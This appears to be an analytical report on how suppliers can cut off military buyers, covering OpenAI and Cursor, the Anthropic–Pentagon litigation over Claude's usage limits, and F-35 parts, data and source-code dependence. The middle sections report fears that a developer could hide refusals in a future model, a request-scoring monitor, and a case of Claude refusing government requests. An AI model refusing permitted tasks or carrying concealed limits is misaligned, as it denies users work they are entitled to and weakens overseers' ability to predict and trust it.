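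OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided. Existing models would keep working until then, but Cursor would receive no new ones. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) explains that programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor after the deadline through their own OpenAI accounts.

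Cursor also had substitutes for OpenAI's models because it offered models from several developers, including Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. He had a reason to play down the damage, and some users may have valued those models highly.

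OpenAI did not carry out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access without naming a new deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The tool, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and gain the GPT-6 family, including its most capable model, Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI obtained stronger protections over the use of its models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

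The threat may have helped OpenAI obtain those protections. If so, a list of completed cutoffs would leave out a threat that worked. SpaceX may have worried more about being denied Astra than about losing older models, which it could replace. But OpenAI also dropped its plan and expanded SpaceX's access. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public, and notes that almost nothing is known about the new protections. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which company conceded more.

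A military that uses a model through a contractor's software could face a similar threat without provoking it. Another company might buy the contractor, and the model's developer might distrust the new owner. The military would then depend on the developer's contract with the contractor, including a notice period it may not have helped negotiate.

### Foreign military buyers

A foreign military cannot use American law against the developer as the Pentagon can, and it also has to consider what Washington might do.

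The US government can restrict access to a model's weights, to the model as a service, or to the people who support it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world. It did not cover published weights. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. American arms export rules can also require government approval before a company helps foreign forces use a weapon. A developer might need a license to send engineers to connect its model to a foreign missile system, even if anyone can buy access to the model.

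How quickly an order from Washington affected a foreign force would depend on how the force ran the model. A developer could close a hosted account the same day. If an American cloud company ran the model in a data center on the buyer's territory, the buyer could physically reach the computers, but the company might still have to obey American orders. A force that already held working weights could keep using them.

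A foreign buyer may therefore face three possible sources of a cutoff. Suppose it puts the chance over the next year at 3% for the developer, 2% for the cloud company and 5% for the US government, and treats the three as independent. The chance of at least one cutoff is

p = 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 9.7%

If the buyer made a concession that removed all risk from Washington, it would still face a chance q of about 4.9% of a cutoff by either company. Under the earlier condition, (p − q) × C(T) > V, the concession is worth making only if what the buyer gives up is worth less than about 4.8% of the harm from a cutoff. The chances are unlikely to be independent in practice, because both companies would want to stay on good terms with Washington and might restrict a service before being ordered to.

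## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, for Anthropic to help it use AI across the department. About eight months later it ordered its staff to remove Claude from all its systems because Anthropic would not permit two uses of the model. Both sides then had to explain themselves in federal court, which produced an unusually detailed record of what an AI developer and a military buyer could do to each other.

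American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on platforms that Anthropic's partners provided. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

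### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

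Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to obey the law would not have met his concern about surveillance.

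On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. An exception for Anthropic could have encouraged other developers to ask for their own, which gave the Pentagon more reason to refuse.

A meeting on 4 December was one of two incidents that made the negotiations harder. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon there that it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits, which he described as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Amodei said the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage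 policy.

In the other incident, Michael said, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation while speaking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court news stories identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or the operation's legality. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use of Claude.

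### From ultimatum to removal order

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had other vendors, which had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would issue a supply chain risk designation, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs.

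Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, although Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal around the same time.

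On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations against Anthropic under two different laws. The California court later examined one of them. The only analysis behind that determination was a four-page memo that Michael had written on 2 March. Michael was still negotiating, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here". The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. He also barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

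### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the Pentagon had crossed the company's limits. In a declaration to the court on 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation. Like the Europeans who suspected a kill switch in the F-35, he feared the supplier could disable a system the military was already using.

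Two Anthropic executives replied in sworn declarations that the company could not do this or see how the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic told the appeals court the same. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it and the Pentagon approves it.

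In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and discussed only the risk from updates. The government later told the California court that real-time access to Claude "is not DoW's true concern" (DoW is the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name for itself). The government said it feared that Anthropic would secretly build limits into a future model before delivering it. Anthropic called this a "retreat" from a "demonstrably false premise", according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*.

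The evidence that Anthropic has no remote kill switch is fairly strong. Anthropic's witnesses had an interest in the outcome, but the Pentagon and its contractors, who control the systems Claude runs on, were well placed to contradict them and did not. The government also did not claim that its audit of the existing technology had found any malfeasance.

Anthropic had weaker evidence about what a future model might contain. The Pentagon tests each model without Anthropic's supervision, using requests that imitate real work, but these tests can miss a rare refusal. The government had no evidence that Anthropic had hidden a limit in Claude or planned to.

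The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court's hearing in May. The same is true of the models the Pentagon buys from OpenAI, so a reason for excluding only Anthropic had to come from the company's conduct or intentions.

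### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic challenged both determinations on 9 March. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under one of the laws go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other determination, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider orders, in a federal trial court in California.

| | California trial court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
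|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest term for the feared act | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2 to 1 |

### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic met this definition because its contract terms would give it an "operational veto". Lin replied that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular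 contracting terms".

She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The law required him to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, provided the assessment instead. The government argued that these errors made no difference.

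Lin held that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth announced their measures the day after Amodei's public refusal. The government said it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected that argument because Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years and nobody had called the company a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

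She also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. As evidence she cited Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The threat is weaker evidence than it seems, because a buyer can badly need a product and still distrust the company that makes it. Michael's email of 4 March is stronger evidence, because it shows that two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he was hoping to sign a contract with it.

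Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, because the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to order military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. But Lin's ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she said it was free to choose another vendor.

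### The D.C. Circuit judgment

The D.C. Circuit had already been more sympathetic to the government, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

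On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the designation. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" the design or operation of information technology. Katsas read "manipulate" broadly, to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the law depended on what Anthropic did and not on why.

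MeriTalk quotes Katsas as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage". Trained refusals don't require a back door, so under this reasoning Anthropic could lose even if it proved that it had no kill switch.

Lin seems to contradict this in her order, where she treats it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot technically enforce its usage policy for the military. The two statements are compatible if hers is about models already delivered and his is about the next one. Anthropic cannot make the Claude on Pentagon systems start refusing a task, but it could train a new version to refuse it. The Pentagon would then have to detect the change during testing.

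The majority also relied on past refusals, noting, according to MeriTalk, that restrictions in Claude had prevented it from doing tasks that government users requested. In California, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The case shows that trained limits can get in a government user's way without anyone intending it, but it is poor evidence that Claude Gov would refuse a military task, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

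Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have used a milder measure, such as ending its contract. According to the National Law Review, the majority accepted Hegseth's wish for a "clean break" because reviewing Claude system by system would be slow, expensive and uncertain. It also held that Anthropic had no right to a hearing before the government acted, since officials had a legitimate need to move quickly. It added that an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, after it had received Anthropic's technical evidence. But by then the Pentagon was defending the decision in two courts, and had more reason to stand by it than in February.

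The two courts' readings of the laws are compatible. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had done business with the company during years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. The courts were judging different actions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Lin's case included the posts in which Trump called Anthropic "woke" and Hegseth complained of its "arrogance", whereas the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the determination under section 4713.

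Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that because the law lists "otherwise manipulate" after sabotage and malicious acts, the phrase should cover only subversive or deceptive manipulation. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

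The National Law Review shares her concern about the law's reach, pointing out that the government could now designate an online software company because it can cut off a customer who does not pay, or a developer because it can send updates. By the same logic, a satellite company that can slow its customers' terminals might be designated. The majority's reading would let the government treat a supplier's ordinary ability to stop or change its product as a security risk, even if the supplier had never threatened to use that ability.

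### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either with the same three judges or with the full court. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, Anthropic argued in its petition that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argued that the Pentagon bypassed the law's notice requirements and that the majority ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation. Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026) lists the former CIA director Leon Panetta among those who urged the full court to take the case.

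The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Henderson's dissent, which warns of consequences for every federal contractor. The full court may still agree with the majority about what the law means.

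The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling still blocks the broader measures.

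### The best case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander has to know before a battle what a weapon or computer system will do. If the developer has trained the system to follow its own view of acceptable uses, the commander has to predict the developer's choices as well as the enemy's. This is a problem even if the developer means well. In the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) says Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials should decide which lawful uses the military makes of its tools.

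As the government argued in California, ending Anthropic's own contract might not have removed that uncertainty, because other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon. Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to deal with subcontractors.

The argument is strongest for uses such as missile defense, where a refusal at the wrong moment could kill people, and much weaker for office work. It would also be more convincing if the Pentagon had avoided other developers with similar limits. OpenAI's red lines also cover domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its classifiers seem to give it more technical control after deployment than Anthropic had. The Pentagon could answer that OpenAI's contract ties its limits largely to existing law, while Anthropic wanted to forbid uses that the law allows.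 But OpenAI's classifiers could still block a lawful request by mistake.

Anthropic's best argument is that it did what a careful manufacturer should do. It knew how its model failed, told the customer, and wrote the limits into terms that the Pentagon had worked under for years. Setting those limits was no more sabotage than an engine maker stating a maximum temperature. The court record contains no instance of Anthropic stopping an operation. When the two sides could not agree, the company offered to help the Pentagon stop using its model, and the Pentagon could have accepted without calling the company a security risk.

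The comparison with an engine maker suits autonomous weapons better than surveillance. A model too unreliable to choose targets may become reliable enough later, and the Pentagon can test whether it has. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance was partly about what a government should be allowed to do. The company told the California court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". The Pentagon therefore had some basis for saying that Anthropic was judging policy as well as engineering. That is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, but it does not show that Anthropic would deceive a customer.

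### Who had leverage over whom

The Pentagon needed Claude for a time. It gave itself six months to replace the model, and Trump threatened legal consequences if Anthropic did not cooperate during that period. In April, after the designation, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

Anthropic could not use this need to win a concession. It refused to permit two uses but offered to keep the service running while the Pentagon found a replacement, and it did not threaten or carry out a cutoff. It could have withheld new models, but that would have taken time to harm the Pentagon.

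The timing of the break mattered a great deal. Suppose that losing Claude does the Pentagon 10 units of harm a month until it has an equally good replacement, which takes six months, and that the Pentagon values unrestricted terms at 40 units. A sudden cutoff would do 60 units of harm, more than the terms are worth to it, so the Pentagon should give way if it is certain that the supplier will carry out the threat. If Claude keeps running for those six months, the harm falls close to zero and the Pentagon should refuse. A buyer that can choose when the break happens therefore removes much of its supplier's leverage.

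The Pentagon could also put pressure on Anthropic by excluding it as a supplier. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue, at least 20 times as much. Most of the loss would come from other customers. More than 100 companies asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

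That estimate is Anthropic's own and assumes that every measure would take full effect. Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, less than a month after the announcement. The D.C. Circuit's majority doubted that the designation had done the company much extra harm, noting that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. Lin thought figures from after her injunction were weak evidence of what would have happened without it.

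Anthropic kept its two exceptions despite the pressure. Amodei was defending limits that the company considered part of its founding purpose, so V, in the earlier notation, was very high. The government also weakened its own threat. Hegseth's ultimatum had implied that Anthropic could avoid designation by complying, but the government said in a court filing that it would worry about secret changes to Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Taken literally, this means that Anthropic could have agreed to everything and still faced designation. The chance of exclusion after complying, q, would then be close to p, leaving little reason to comply.

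Neither side changed the other's position, but the Pentagon ended the dispute in a stronger position. It could sign with OpenAI, while Anthropic had no other customer equivalent to the US Defense Department, despite having many others. This advantage depends on competition. If Claude had been the only model able to do an urgent task, six months might have been too short to replace it, and the Pentagon would have had more reason to accept the two exceptions.

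The designation may have had more effect on companies that were not in court. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI developers and defense contractors, while the D.C. Circuit's majority saw a dispute over a contract term. If a developer now privately drops a restriction to avoid designation, it will have yielded to the Pentagon's leverage, and the public may never hear about it.

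## How military buyers protect themselves against a cutoff

Anthropic kept Claude running for the Pentagon while officials looked for a replacement, but buyers cannot count on every supplier to do the same. Buyers can prepare for a cutoff by stockpiling parts, repairing or building equipment at home, obtaining technical data or source code, buying from a second supplier, or developing their own weapons. Each of these measures costs money and protects against only some kinds of cutoff.

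### Stockpiles

A stockpile is worth most to a buyer that can get parts from another source before it runs out. In the earlier example of a two-year war, a buyer had enough parts for six months but needed twelve months to bring in another source, and suffered 60 units of harm. If it doubled its stock, the new source would be ready just as the old parts ran out, so the buyer would avoid all 60 units of harm and the supplier would have no leverage. A buyer with no other source would also save 60 units by doubling its stock, but its fleet would still be grounded for a year.

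The Pentagon's spending gives some idea of what a reserve of F-35 parts would cost. In 2025 it launched a $13.7 billion plan to make American F-35s more ready to fly by 2030. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, about $7.3 billion of this would buy spare parts and materials for depots. That is about $9 million for each of roughly 800 aircraft, or some $360 million for a European fleet of 40 at the same rate. The American money will go toward an existing shortage, so a reserve against a cutoff would cost extra.

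F-35 buyers also have a legal problem with stockpiling. According to a 2023 GAO report quoted by Breaking Defense, the countries in the program do not own the spare parts for their aircraft. They share a pool that the Pentagon owns and the main contractors manage. In an emergency, a government could seize the parts stored on its territory, but it would break its agreement with Washington and take parts that other allies might need.

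Stored parts also age, and an upgrade to the aircraft can make them useless. Even a large stock can lack the one component that fails first, as Iran found with its ten years' worth of F-14 spares.

### Local production and repair

Japan built most of its F-15 fighters under license from their American maker. The United States withheld the aircraft's electronic warfare equipment, so Japan developed its own. This was expensive, but Japan's engineers could repair and change the equipment themselves. A buyer must either develop whatever a license leaves out or keep depending on the supplier for it.

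A local factory may also make parts that are of little use in a cutoff. Sprenger (2026), in *Rheinmetall finishes first F-35 mid-section at high-tech plant in rural Germany*, reports that the German arms company Rheinmetall has completed its first center fuselage for an F-35A. New aircraft need center fuselages, but existing aircraft rarely need replacements, so the plant could do little to keep Germany's F-35s flying. It does give Germany a way to slow American production, though the American company Northrop Grumman makes the same section in California. Turkey was expelled from the F-35 program even though a Turkish company made these sections too.

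Repair workshops are more useful in a cutoff. In the earlier example, the fleet shrank by half in 23 months if local workshops could fix 40% of failed parts, and in 15 months if they could fix 10%. But workshops need test equipment, trained staff and enough work to justify the expense, which a country with 30 or 40 aircraft may not have. Neighboring countries can share the cost of a regional workshop, but then each depends on the others to keep repairing its parts after the US government objects. A workshop also needs permission to open the components it repairs, and many F-35 components arrive sealed.

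### Britain and the source code

In 2006 Britain tried to secure control over the software of the F-35, then usually called the Joint Strike Fighter, before committing to buy the aircraft. It had promised about $2 billion toward development, more than any other foreign partner. British ministers wanted "operational sovereignty", meaning the ability to use, maintain and upgrade the aircraft without asking Washington each time. They were interested in the source code, the human-readable form of the software, because without it British engineers could not correct a fault or add a British missile by themselves.

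In March 2006 Paul Drayson, the minister for defense procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the aircraft unless it received the technology it needed. In May President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft while keeping its operational sovereignty. Parliament's defense committee wanted firmer guarantees and urged the government to prepare a backup plan. In December Drayson signed the agreement for the next phase of the program and said he had the assurances he wanted.

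Those assurances turned out not to include the source code. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who handled the program's international affairs at the Pentagon, told Reuters that the United States would not give the code to any partner and would instead run a reprogramming center in Florida. British staff now prepare mission data files there.

Britain negotiated over the F-35 when its position was strongest, before it had signed, because its departure would have embarrassed Washington and raised the price for other buyers. It got a promise about what it would be able to do with the aircraft, but the United States kept control of the means to do it. British forces now expect to wait until the early 2030s to use two European-made missiles, Meteor and SPEAR 3, on their F-35s, partly because they still depend on American software that is delayed.

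Source code would have been of limited help to Britain. Engineers who change one part of a program with millions of lines need a laboratory to check that they have not broken another part. Britain would also have had to fit its changes into each American update or do without the update. Israel chose a less demanding option and negotiated the right to add its own software to the aircraft.

Partners did better when they asked for something narrower. Insinna reports that at least two countries once threatened to leave the program, and that they wanted to limit what the United States could learn about their operations from ALIS, the logistics network. Some threatened to stop sending data altogether. The head of the program said that nobody had made such a threat to him. In August 2018 the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a $26 million contract to develop controls on that data, and some partners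 were using them by 2019. The controls limit what the United States can see but don't protect against a cutoff, which may be why Washington was willing to pay for them.

### How far the Pentagon depends on its own contractors

The US government can cut off foreign F-35 operators, but it cannot fully maintain the aircraft without its contractors. Marine Corps Times' *GAO blasts contractor-led F-35 maintenance as costly, slow* (2023) traces much of this dependence to a decision early in the program not to obtain Lockheed Martin's technical data. The equipment mechanics use to service the jets is also proprietary, so contractors have to come and fix it when it breaks, which can take months.

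CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* explains that acquisition rules once encouraged the Pentagon to leave long-term support to contractors, who then often controlled the data needed for repairs. Buying less data made a weapon cheaper at first.

The law gives the Pentagon rights to some of the technical data it needs. According to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), the government has unlimited rights to data that it alone paid to develop, and narrower rights to data that a company developed with its own money. It also has unlimited rights to the data needed for operation, maintenance, installation and training, no matter who paid, except for "detailed manufacturing or process data." The government may therefore have the right to instructions for removing a broken pump but not to the information needed to make a new one.

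The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at five programs, including the F-35 and the Virginia-class submarine, and found that gaps in data rights had made the programs dependent on single suppliers. Programs have few ways to fix this once a weapon is in service. GAO recommended in 2014 that the F-35 program write a strategy for obtaining intellectual property, and the program released one in July 2025.

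The Pentagon also relies on contractors to know what parts it has. GAO's *F-35 Program*, published on 9 November 2026, found that the Pentagon lacked complete records of the shared pool's roughly 26 million parts, which are worth about $31 billion and sit in more than 700 facilities. *Pentagon under scrutiny over F-35 jet parts worth $1.3B* (Cook, 2026) reports that the main contractors usually had separate records of the 17,000 parts missing from the Pentagon's system, though those records may also contain errors.

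The Vanguard USA reports that the Pentagon's system does not connect to those of Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney, so it misses parts as they move. Only 29% of the part records in one December 2025 contractor submission had serial numbers. Fakti.bg's *Pentagon Cannot Track $31 Billion Worth of F-35 Parts* says that some records may be more than three months out of date, and that the program office is developing a real-time connection.

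GAO describes failures of bookkeeping and planning, not contractors threatening to withhold anything. The contractors' leverage over the Pentagon is mostly commercial and results in high prices and slow repairs. Lockheed Martin could hardly cut off the US government, which is its largest customer and could compel it to deliver, but a foreign buyer has no such power over the company.

American F-35s are often unavailable even with full support. In June 2026 GAO reported that the share of time they could fly at least one of their missions had fallen from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. Foreign fleets may do better or worse, but a fleet that is often waiting for parts is less able to withstand a cutoff. Its operator would also struggle to tell an unannounced political delay from an ordinary shortage.

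### The right to repair

Since 2025 the Pentagon has been trying to get more of this data through the "right to repair". Roll Call's *Defense contractors fight back against NDAA repair language* (2025) reports that Hegseth ordered the Army that April to seek repair rights in new contracts, and to change existing ones where intellectual property restrictions limited its ability to do maintenance. Congress considered repair provisions for the 2026 defense policy bill but dropped them from the final version.

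On 4 June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, with an amendment to give the Pentagon access to critical repair data, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reports that in July the second-highest officer in the Marine Corps wrote a letter about the problems that contractors' limits on repair data were causing.

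Later that month, Robertson (2026), in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*, expected a repair provision to become law because both the House and the Senate had included one. But Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, doubted that major reforms would survive negotiations over the final text. Both versions still contained repair provisions at that point, so the outcome was open.

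Companies object that they will invest less in new technology if the government can hand their designs to competitors. ITIF's *Defense Right to Repair Proposals Shouldn’t Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025) calls the legislation "a solution in search of a problem". The Lexington Institute, a think tank that receives money from defense companies, argues in *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade* that parts shortages do more harm than missing data. It points out that parts accounted for 70% of the Bradley armored vehicle's shortfall in readiness.

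The Bradley figure separates the two problems less clearly than the Lexington Institute suggests. An army can run short of a part because only one company has the data to make it. The Maritime Executive's *GAO* (2025) says this leaves the Pentagon "wholly dependent" on manufacturers' stocks and delivery times. But an army that has the data still needs someone to build a factory or find one with spare capacity.

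American reform would not automatically help foreign buyers. According to the Lexington Institute, the House committee's proposal would make "government-purpose rights" the default. These rights let the US government use technical data and share it with other contractors for government work. Washington could also pass the data to an ally if it chose to. The reform would therefore reduce the company's control over repairs more than Washington's.

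### Second suppliers and home-made weapons

A buyer with fighters from two countries can keep part of its air force flying after either country cuts it off, though it has to support both types. The protection is weaker if both aircraft contain parts from the same country. Sweden's Gripen E, which several F-35 buyers have considered as an alternative, has an American engine, and the United States can refuse permission to export that engine.

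Countries that develop their own weapons often still depend on imported parts. Turkey's new fighter, the KAAN, first flew in 2024 on American engines. In September 2025 Turkey's foreign minister complained that licenses for more of them were held up in the US Congress. American engines for India's Tejas fighter arrived more than a year late because the manufacturer had production problems, not because of a political dispute. Both countries plan to replace imported engines eventually, but a modern fighter engine is one of the hardest machines to build.

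A country can still benefit from developing a weapon that is only partly independent of foreign suppliers. It controls the software and mission data, and it can stockpile engines more easily than it can replace every part of a foreign aircraft. But development takes many years, during which the country still needs foreign fighters. Domestic development can therefore reduce dependence in the 2040s, but it does very little to protect a government against a cutoff next year.

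### What F-35 buyers did after March 2025

The kill switch dispute did not cause a general retreat from the F-35. La Gazette France reports more than 623 sold to 13 of America's NATO allies and six other countries, and a new Pentagon order for at least 850 aircraft over ten years. Buyers' decisions since the dispute began vary a good deal. Defence24's *Switzerland will pay more for fewer F-35s. Europe continues buying American fighters* covers the first two buyers in the table and Portugal, and La Gazette France covers Canada.

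| Country | Decision or position | Main known reason |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Ordered 16 more in October 2025, for a total of 43 | Adding to a fleet it already flies |
| Switzerland | Expects about 30 instead of 36 | Higher price |
| Canada | Reviewing its order for 88, but keeping the first 16 | Trade dispute and threats from Trump |
| Portugal | Undecided in October 2026 | Weighing American and European offers |
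| Spain | Ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 | Preference for European industry |

Denmark ordered more F-35s even though it had more political reason than any other buyer to fear a cutoff, since Trump was demanding Greenland. In June 2026 Denmark's national auditors found that the government had underestimated the 30-year cost of buying and flying its first 27 F-35s by 14 billion kroner (about €1.9 billion). Denmark and the United States reached an agreement about Greenland's security in September 2026.

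Switzerland has stayed in the program, and its fleet is smaller because of cost, not political protest. The government had told the public that the price was fixed, but the contract did not guarantee it for all 36 aircraft. Parliament added about $480 million to the original budget of $7.35 billion, but the total may still cover only 30. Buying all 36 would take about $1.34 billion more than the original budget.

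Canada's review of its F-35 order is the best evidence that politics can affect a purchase. Canada began the review in March 2025 because of its trade dispute with the United States and Trump's threats, and it has considered combining the F-35 with another fighter such as the Gripen. It has not canceled its commitment to the first 16 F-35s. A mixed fleet might give Canada some protection, but Canada would still need American engines for the Gripens and American support for the F-35s.

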